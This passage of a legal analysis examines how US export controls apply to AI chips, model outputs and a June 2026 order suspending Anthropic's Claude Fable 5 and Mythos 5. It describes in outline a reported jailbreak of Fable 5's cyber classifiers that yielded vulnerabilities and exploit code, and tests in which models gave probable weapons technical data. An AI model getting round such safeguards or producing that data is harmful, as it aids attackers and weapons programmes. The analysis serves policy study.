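The two arrangements in Virginia fall outside the section because it covers only exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. As the National Law Review points out, chips in an American data centre have not been exported. This is an odd result for a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips, and it leaves unsolved part of the problem that the sponsors of the Cloud Security Act described. BIS may have thought it could monitor American data centres more easily, or that its authority over them was weaker.

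It is unclear whether the rule covers the last arrangement. The rule applies to a data centre's customers if they provide models to restricted companies, and BIS could interpret providing a model as only handing over its weights or as also answering a restricted company's prompts. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as covering remote access used "to train or supply models", which fits either reading.

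The rule's reach also depends on how BIS would count the computing power. Suppose an American developer rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia to run its model and has one Chinese corporate subscriber. The total is far above the threshold if BIS counts every rented chip, but it is probably a handful of chips if BIS counts only the computing that serves the subscriber. The second method seems more sensible, since the threshold concerns the access that restricted companies receive. It would leave nearly all ordinary subscriptions outside the rule.

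Even on the broadest reading, an operator or supplier would apply for a licence to use the chips in a certain way, and BIS would not decide whether the model itself was safe to offer. The section also does not restrict people for being foreign persons. A French company can use as much computing as it likes unless it is acting for a restricted company, and so can its employees who are Chinese citizens.

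The rule therefore does not make using a finished model an export. Wiley concludes that it narrows BIS's earlier position on remote use. The reasoning of the 2009 and 2014 opinions still seems to apply to a model on an American server.

### Whether BIS had the authority

WilmerHale's main doubt is that BIS now appears to regulate a service as well as chip exports. The companies providing the service may be foreign and may have had no part in importing the hardware. If a Malaysian operator rents servers in Malaysia to a Chinese client over the internet, no item crosses a border and the operator keeps the chips.

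BIS says it is still regulating the chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, quotes the rule's description of the control as "a logical extension of existing controls". The EAR already treated a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer, and in BIS's view an operator makes such a change when it starts serving restricted companies above the threshold.

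There is some precedent for this. In the 2009 opinion, BIS discussed a licence exception for computers, which barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using the exported machines in person or over a network. BIS said that this condition applied even if the owner used the computer to provide a service that was not subject to the EAR, but it exempted cloud systems in which nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 made licences for certain chips conditional on the recipient screening out unauthorised remote users. But in these cases the exporter accepted the conditions in return for permission to export, whereas a data centre operator that bought its chips when no licence was necessary accepted no such conditions.

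BIS's argument is strongest for new shipments, where a supplier exports a listed item knowing what it will be used for and needs a licence because of that use. End-use controls have long worked this way. The argument is somewhat weaker when an operator changes customers after the chips are delivered, because it depends on treating a new rental contract as a transfer of the chips.

The legal basis for requiring a licence is weakest for data centres that were already serving restricted companies when the rule took effect. An operator that continues this service has not exported anything or changed how it uses its chips. WilmerHale observe that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licences due within 90 days would lift. BIS may instead be able to rely on the threat of future export restrictions, since it can refuse to let an uncooperative operator buy more chips even if the operator's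 present service is legal.

BIS has a second argument for these data centres, based on an older control, § 744.23. Since October 2023, that section has required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if they are "for" a company headquartered in China or Macau. BIS now maintains that this always included chips that provide more than 50% of their computing power to such a company. It encourages suppliers that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. The National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed for three years without anyone noticing, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says that the earlier rules arguably did not prevent remote access through other countries.

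BIS's reading of "for" is possible, since someone can buy a machine for the benefit of a customer who will never own it. But BIS had published advice that selling computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and a court might well refuse to penalise companies for relying on it. The older section also leaves part of the gap open. An operator with 10,000 H100s that rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese company is far over the new threshold but far below 50%. If it made that arrangement before November 2026, neither section clearly prohibits it from continuing.

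Nvidia has apparently chosen to avoid these questions. It told customers it would not sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report relayed by ABP Live.

Even if a court accepted all of BIS's arguments about hardware, those arguments would not cover a model running on chips in Virginia. Those chips have never left the United States, so BIS could not say that a foreign user's question changed the use of an exported item.

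## Controlled technical knowledge in what a model writes

Sending a model's answer abroad can be an export even if letting a foreigner use the model is not, because US law controls certain technical information regardless of who or what produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives the example of a missile-guidance schematic, which is as dangerous when a model generates it as when someone leaks it in a document.

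### What counts as controlled knowledge

The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, whatever form the information takes. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* mentions drawings, formulas and conversations as examples. A poem or a piece of tax advice is not technology, so the EAR do not apply to it.

Most technology needs no licence for most destinations. The University of Washington's *General Technology Note* reproduces the rule that the control list covers technology "required" for developing, producing or using a listed item. Roughly, information is "required" only if it is what lets the item reach the performance that put it on the list. If a laser is listed for its power, the method of reaching that power is required technology, but the method of painting its casing isn't.

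The EAR exclude published information, the results of fundamental research, teaching in ordinary university courses, and the contents of open patents, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. But some encryption software remains subject to the EAR even after publication, as do files posted online that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make certain firearms, according to *Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

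ITAR's parallel term is "technical data", which the eCFR's *Technical data* defines mainly as information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defence article. The term also covers related classified information and software. It excludes principles commonly taught in schools and universities, basic descriptions of what a weapon does, and anything in the public domain.

ITAR's definition of "public domain" is narrower than the EAR's definition of "published". The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* lists books, periodicals, patents, open conferences in the United States, unrestricted websites and releases that the US government has authorised. Just Security warns that some information that counts as published under the EAR may not be in the public domain under ITAR, because ITAR names specific channels.

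The Energy Department controls nuclear knowledge under separate rules, 10 CFR Part 810. These cover technology for activities such as enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel and building reactors. They also cover "assistance", including instruction, training and consulting, so an American who coaches foreign engineers may need authorisation even if she hands over no documents. A general authorisation covers much civil nuclear work with partner countries, while work with other countries usually needs specific approval. Part 810 excludes publicly available information and the results of fundamental research. A model that guides an engineer through a problem over several hours is more like a consultant than a shipment of documents, so the concept of assistance arguably fits it better than the EAR's definition of technology.

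### An answer that restates published science

Suppose a student in Nairobi asks how a well-known type of chemical reaction works, and the model gives her the textbook explanation. The information is outside the EAR, and ITAR and Part 810 would not cover it either, so nobody needs a licence. It therefore does not matter who the exporter is or whether the developer knows where she lives. The government would also have trouble defending a rule against such answers in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, may give model outputs some protection.

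It can be hard to prove that an answer restates public material. A model does not normally record which training documents a fact came from, so the developer may have to search for a public source afterwards. The training data may also include documents that were never lawfully made public.

Company safety policies may count help with a biological weapon as dangerous even if every fact came from a library. Export law excludes published information, so it mostly ignores such help unless the developer knows that it is going to a weapons programme.

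### An answer that repeats a customer's data

An American aerospace supplier uploads controlled drawings to a model in Virginia and asks for a summary. Nobody has exported anything if only American engineers in Ohio read the summary, but once a colleague in Munich opens the same conversation, controlled technology has been exported to Germany.

The supplier is probably the exporter, just as an American customer is when it puts other controlled data on a cloud, because the supplier knew what the drawings were and chose who could see the conversation. The answer is therefore fairly clear under the EAR, but BIS's opinions on cloud computing do not bind the State Department, which administers ITAR, and many aerospace drawings fall under ITAR.

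The EAR's exception for encrypted files would not help much if the model ran in Ireland, because an ordinary model has to process the drawings in readable form.

Responsibility shifts if the developer trains its next model on customers' conversations and that model reproduces the drawings for a stranger in another country. The developer is then the more likely exporter, because it chose to train on the data and offer the model, while the supplier did not choose this recipient. The training set could itself be controlled, since JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* says a dataset reflecting the performance specifications of weapons may be technical data.

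The developer could still be fined even if it did not know that the drawings were there. Just Security explains that civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government does not have to prove intent or knowledge. A criminal conviction under ECRA requires a wilful violation, so an honest mistake should not lead to one.

### An answer found in no public source

Suppose a model works out an unpublished way to improve a listed component and sends it to a user in Paris. Under BIS's definitions, modifying an existing design creates a new item, and information about the modified design is technology for developing or producing that item. If the improved component still fits an entry on the control list, the model's answer can be controlled technology even though no human ever wrote it down.

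Whether export controls apply is less clear when the model only collects scattered public facts into a usable procedure. Just Security argues that the result can be controlled because the combined version was never public. This argument is convincing when the model supplies a missing step, but less so when every step has a public source and the model contributes only the order, because a librarian who photocopied the same articles for a foreign reader would export nothing controlled.

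Current models can apparently produce controlled information. In tests described in Just Security, the Law Reform Institute worked with an ITAR specialist and asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category of weapon. The institute kept the categories secret to avoid publishing a guide for evading the rules, so outsiders cannot check its judgment. It also did not build anything to find out whether the answers were correct. Correctness could matter legally, since a wrong instruction is arguably not "required" to make anything.

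Just Security concludes that the developer of a closed model is the most defensible choice of exporter, because the foreign user is the recipient and the developer decides who gets access and which safeguards to install. On this view, a jailbreak does not automatically excuse the developer. BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing suggests the opposite, but it concerned a provider that supplied only machines, while an AI developer supplies the knowledge in the answer. Just Security's argument is therefore stronger, although no agency has adopted it.

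A developer could argue that a model's answer counts as published because the EAR cover information available through a subscription that anyone may buy in their definition of "published". Just Security rejects this argument because each answer goes to one person. That seems right for an answer that nobody else has received. If the developer posted the same text on an open website, however, the text would apparently fall outside the EAR, even though far more people could read it.

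If the developer is the exporter, it has to make licensing decisions without the facts it needs. Classifying technical information can take an expert hours, and whether a transfer needs a licence depends on the recipient's nationality and location. Just Security gives the example of a transfer that may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, could be a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and may be prohibited for a Russian in Russia. A chatbot has to answer within seconds, and the user may have lied about their nationality and location. Refusing every question near a controlled subject would block much ordinary engineering and research.

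The government could reduce the problem by saying which few subjects matter most and what precautions it considers sufficient, roughly as Just Security recommends. In July 2026, The National Law Review said BIS's replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule might cover model outputs. The November rule did not cover them, so developers still have no specific rule on what their models write.

### Employees and safety testers

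Developers face the same uncertainty when their own employees use internal models. Unreleased models may be more capable than the public ones and have fewer safeguards. If a foreign employee in San Francisco gets controlled technology from such a model, the company may have made a deemed export to that employee's country. Universities and defence contractors handle similar risks with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, restricted access and records of who saw what. According to Just Security, AI companies could adapt these plans, including by logging how employees use internal models.

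This complicates safety testing, in which specialists try to draw out the answers that export law might control. Lawfare notes that many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, and that the rules can restrict sharing certain biological information with them even in San Francisco. It cites a paper in *Science*, written by researchers working in the United States, Switzerland and Britain, that helped fix weaknesses in the screening of synthetic DNA orders. A company that follows its safety policy by hiring the best available tester could therefore need an export licence to let that person do the test.

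### The control on intrusion software

The closest earlier attempt to control a cyber capability began in 2013 under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on common control lists and write them into their own laws. Companies had been selling surveillance tools to repressive governments, and the members wanted to restrict that trade.

The new control concerned "intrusion software", which BIS defines as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside. The members controlled the products used to create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself; doing so would have covered anyone who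 crossed a border with an infected laptop.

Security researchers objected strongly when BIS proposed its version in May 2015. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. The researcher then explains the exploit to the company that has to fix the flaw, which may be in another country. Under the proposal, that explanation could have counted as technology for developing intrusion software. A multinational company might have needed licences for its own engineers to discuss a flaw in its own product. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. BIS also planned to deny licences by default for products that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws still unknown to the software's maker. But these are the exploits that defenders most urgently need to study.

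BIS did not adopt the proposal, and the United States asked the other members to change the control. In 2017, the members agreed to exempt technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. BIS's definition of vulnerability disclosure includes reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it and analysing it with them.

The United States brought the control into force in March 2022, with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). ACE permits exports of most listed cybersecurity items to most destinations. It excludes embargoed countries and most government users in countries such as China and Russia, and it limits what private users there may receive. Exporters cannot use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission.

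The control is a poor fit for frontier models. A general-purpose model may be very good at writing exploits, but it wasn't specially designed to write them, so its weights are hard to classify as a tool for creating intrusion software. The exploits it writes may be intrusion software, which the control deliberately excludes. An explanation of how to develop them is more likely to be controlled technology, unless the user is disclosing a flaw or responding to an attack. The developer would have to judge the user's purpose, since the same explanation can help someone repair a system or break into it.

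### Support for weapons programmes and military intelligence

A US company can also break the EAR by helping certain customers, even if it sends no controlled information. Section 744.6 of the EAR, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* (eCFR), requires a licence to support chemical or biological weapons anywhere, and nuclear explosives or missiles in many countries. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended the section to cover support for military intelligence, which is now restricted for China, Russia and several other countries. Support includes any service that the provider knows may assist such a weapons programme or military intelligence body.

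For this section, "US person" includes American companies and anyone in the United States. The Indian engineer in San Francisco is therefore a foreign person when someone shows controlled technology to her, but a US person when she provides a service.

Answering questions through a hosted model is a service. If a developer knows that its customer works for Chinese military intelligence, the answers could count as support even if they only restate textbooks. Section 744.6 excludes published information, but only from a separate set of restrictions on helping Chinese chipmakers. If the customer is anonymous and the developer has no reason to suspect her, the general prohibition does not apply.

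BIS can require a US person to get a licence for an activity by notifying them that it "could involve" forbidden support. It may give this notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. Applications to support military intelligence face a presumption of denial. BIS refuses applications to support the weapons programmes if the help would make a material contribution to them.

In *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), BIS proposed extending § 744.6 to other military users, military production and civilian intelligence services. The text in force in August 2026 did not include these additions, so a service to an ordinary Chinese army unit would not automatically fall under the section, though other rules might prohibit it.

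BIS applied these restrictions to AI training in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued on 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. The statement covers training for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Supplying advanced chips for such training, changing the use of chips already delivered, or providing a service may require a licence if the party doing so knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer, for example, does not meet this test.

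Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes the statement as a warning to cloud providers that could let BIS attribute knowledge to them later. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training, even if they broke no US rule.

The statement interprets existing rules, so its force depends more on those rules than on its own wording. Section 744.6 was still in force in August 2026 and had last been amended in January 2025, before the statement. A US company that knowingly helped to train a model for Chinese military intelligence would therefore have needed a licence whether or not BIS kept the statement. The November 2026 rule added a separate test based on computing power, which applies even when nobody suspects a military purpose. The older restrictions still matter for projects below that threshold and for services that involve no shipment of chips.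 The statement mentions only training, but § 744.6 covers any service, including answers from a finished model.

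## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Until June 2026, no US rule clearly required a licence to let a foreigner use a finished model on an American server. The Commerce Department then imposed that requirement on Anthropic alone, and it remained in force for 18 days. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

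### One model in two forms

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing its strongest cyber models with trusted partners. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, the two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

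News reports often use "Mythos" for both Mythos 5 and an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos in April, presumably meaning Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 came out two months later.

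Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous cyber work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they block plainly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders do. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin to make harmful ones less likely to get through. At launch, blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

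Anthropic warned at launch that it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company tried to ensure that any jailbreak would be either narrow or very expensive to produce, and that it monitored use to catch successful attacks. It kept customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose.

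### Amazon's report

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic said the researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

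Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with senior officials himself. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative, since an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing, so a shutdown could have hurt it financially.

At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that these companies had found a workaround too. If so, officials had more evidence than Amazon's report. But Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

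The government and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. Nolan relays Politico's report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

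The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the shutdown to the following day, but Anthropic's statement and the Axios timeline place it on Friday.

White House adviser David Sacks wrote on Saturday that the administration had asked Amodei to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model". Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* quotes his claim that Amodei refused and that the government then acted "reluctantly". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. Both sides could be partly right. Anthropic evidently did not withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, but it may have declined to take the model down within 90 minutes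 and still been willing to repair it. It would also have had trouble repairing the flaw because nobody had described it to the company.

The sides also disagree about what the government had accepted before the release. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials the planned date several times and they had not objected. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, goes further, citing a person close to Anthropic who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complain that Anthropic failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June, which provided for government review of frontier models before release. That review was voluntary, so the officials were accusing Anthropic of poor cooperation, not of breaking a rule.

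### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order as an "is informed" letter, the type BIS had used for Nvidia's H20 chip. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's central demand, that Anthropic apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or transfer of the two models, including deemed exports. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

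The order's stated reason was the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. But Lutnick presented no facts to support this and, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. He relied on a power over emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence, and lawyers dispute whether either supports the order.

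The requirement was much broader than the stated risk. It covered a nurse in Manchester and a Canadian programmer in Seattle as well as an intelligence officer in Beijing. Anthropic already prohibited use of its products from within China, apparently the country officials feared most, so the order made the least difference there. One possible justification for the order's breadth is that a hostile intelligence service could pose as a customer in a friendly country, which a ban limited to China and Russia would not stop.

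Anthropic could not apply the order to foreigners alone. Blocking connections from abroad would have left foreign nationals inside the United States with access. To exclude them, Anthropic would have had to establish every user's nationality or immigration status. It had no reliable way to do this in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Even an honest mistake about a user could have led to a fine. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

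In principle, Anthropic could have reopened the models gradually to Americans who proved their citizenship. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, noted that such checks might once have been unthinkable but were becoming more common across new technologies (Ma 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). Citizenship checks would not have solved the problem inside Anthropic, because the order also applied to its foreign employees, who presumably included some of the people needed to study and repair the safeguards.

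The shutdown affected people with no connection to the dispute. British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. An American customer with employees in Canada sued the government on 23 June. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the administration to lift the restrictions because defenders had lost the models too.

### Two accounts of the risk

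Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, a complete bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround did this. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass Mythos's level of capability, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration.

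Some officials apparently also suspected Chinese access, but accounts differ. According to Nolan, the news site Semafor reported that a China-linked group might already have used Amazon's jailbreak. Tom's Hardware reported a suspicion that the group had accessed Mythos itself and might reproduce its abilities, for instance by training another model on its answers. The reports cite no evidence for either version, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. The two versions would also need different remedies, because better filters on Fable 5 would not stop somebody from getting into Mythos through a careless partner.

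According to Anthropic, the technique achieved very little. In its statement on the day of the order, the company described the bypass as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and said this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In a post on 30 June, it added that Fable 5 had written the code demonstrating an exploit, which it had not mentioned in its first statement.

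By then Anthropic had tested other models on the same material. It reported that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration could produce what Fable 5 had produced. The weakest of the eight was probably Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

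These tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because a problem that all eight models can solve reveals little about what Fable 5 could do to a harder target once someone got past its safeguards. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post does not describe any trials on harder targets.

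Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, supported Anthropic after reading Amazon's findings. She said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask, and that this was "not a jailbreak". Her view carries some weight because she is an outside expert and saw the document, although Anthropic showed it to her. Her argument differs slightly from that of Anthropic, which accepts that the prompts got round a safeguard but says they produced only borderline behaviour that it had blocked out of caution.

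The security experts who wrote to Lutnick made another argument in their letter, which Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, helped to organise. Hendrix's *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* summarises it as the claim that Mythos-class models are quite good at finding and weaponising vulnerabilities, but not uniquely good. If that is right, the administration had little reason to single out Anthropic. But Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. The company therefore agrees with the officials who restricted it on this point, and its defence depends on Fable 5's safeguards having blocked access to those abilities.

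Much of that defence relies on Anthropic's own statements. The company provided the comparison with other models, and it said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that various groups had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. It is also the only source for the opinion of the government's evaluators. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

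If Anthropic reported that opinion accurately, the department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that its secretary had treated as inadequate, which is awkward for the government. But even very strong safeguards can have one serious gap, and the evaluators may have formed their view only after the order.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked him to explain the technical evaluations behind the order, and to say whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. Those answers would do much to resolve the dispute. On the evidence made public by the time the order ended, Anthropic's account of the report is more convincing, because Anthropic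 named the models it tested and officials offered no comparable test for their much larger claim.

### The exemption of 26 June

In a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first, Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were now in place for certain trusted partners. (Mayer Brown's summary on Mondaq puts the gap between the letters at one week, but the dates it gives are 14 days apart.)

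The letter removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list has more than 100 American organisations, including major companies and government agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged.

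Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes some sense because the government could approve its users one organisation at a time, whereas Fable 5 was open to anybody and depended on its filters. But the exemption fits poorly with the original ban on foreign nationals, because it in effect made access depend on a user's employer instead of their nationality. An Indian analyst at a listed American bank could use Mythos 5 again, while an American at an unlisted firm could use neither model.

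### The settlement of 30 June

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again the next day. The model had been offline for more than two weeks after three days on the market.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, and an attacker can keep trying. If the classifier stopped exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Anthropic says that when the classifier fails, the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The company's monitoring might also catch someone who tried that many times.

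The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, which, according to the company's own tests, could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic was right about the risk, the repair did little to hinder attackers and made the product somewhat worse for programmers, but if officials were right that the technique gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, the repair fixed a serious security flaw.

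According to Lutnick, as quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Anthropic also promised to look for and address security risks in the two models, work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for them and for future models, and report malicious activity.

In its own, more detailed post, Anthropic said it would give designated government partners early access to new models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its staff would work alongside the government's testers. If somebody found a significant jailbreak, Anthropic would notify officials quickly and let them test the new safeguards. It would also show them its reports on malicious use before publishing them. It promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and said it would help develop a voluntary, industry-wide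 security standard. As part of that effort, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It also set up round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks.

Some of this continued older work, since Anthropic had cooperated with the government on testing for nearly two years. None of the published promises gives the government a formal veto over a release, but Lutnick kept a strong way to enforce them. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) quotes his warning that the department could impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments. A promise to work "diligently" with officials is hard to measure, so the company might not know in advance what would break it.

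Other developers learned even less about what could trigger an order against them. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, took the lifting of the controls as a sign that the government now had a process for setting standards for American models. That seems generous, because the published terms describe how Anthropic will cooperate but don't specify a test result that would trigger another order. Murphy had warned that unpredictable action could lead companies to keep more models in-house and tell the government less about the models' weaknesses. Anthropic promised to tell the government more, but it made that promise after losing its two best models overnight.

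### Mythos 5 after the order

When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to only some of its previous users, the group of American organisations approved on 26 June. It was still "coordinating" with the government about the other Glasswing partners, domestic and international. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes both models as available again to their respective users, which overlooks the partners still waiting.

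One likely reason for the delay, Semafor reports, is that US officials had worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. The new classifier on Fable 5 did not address that concern. Foreign defenders therefore still could not use Mythos 5 without the US government's agreement, although Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give it to them.

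## Whether the law supported the June 2026 order

The Commerce Department withdrew its order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after 18 days. No court appears to have decided whether the order was legal, and lawyers disagreed. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, found the legal framework "facially plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, while the Harvard Law Review called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". They differed partly because Rozenshtein wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter and had to guess which provisions it relied on.

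Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq identifies two possible legal bases for the order: § 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, on emerging and foundational technologies, and § 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, on foreign military intelligence. Both apply only when somebody exports, reexports or transfers an item. For either to support the order, a model must therefore also count as an item, and a chat with it as an export.

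### Imposing a licence requirement by letter

The form of the order is its least controversial part. ECRA, in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) chapter, directs Commerce to set up processes for notifying people individually that they need a licence (§ 4813(a)(15)). According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used "is informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and often follows the letters with public rules.

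Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reports that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review. ECRA partly supports Kessler's position, because section 4813 requires Commerce to consult those departments when it establishes the process for sending letters but does not clearly require it to consult them about each one.

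The Anthropic letter was unusual because it covered every foreign person instead of a few suspect buyers. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the requirement would also last until BIS revised or rescinded it, whereas a temporary listing under 0Y521 lapses after a year unless BIS renews it.

### Emerging and foundational technologies

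Section 4817(a) of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title requires the President to run an interagency process to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect American development of it, and whether controls would limit its spread. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment.

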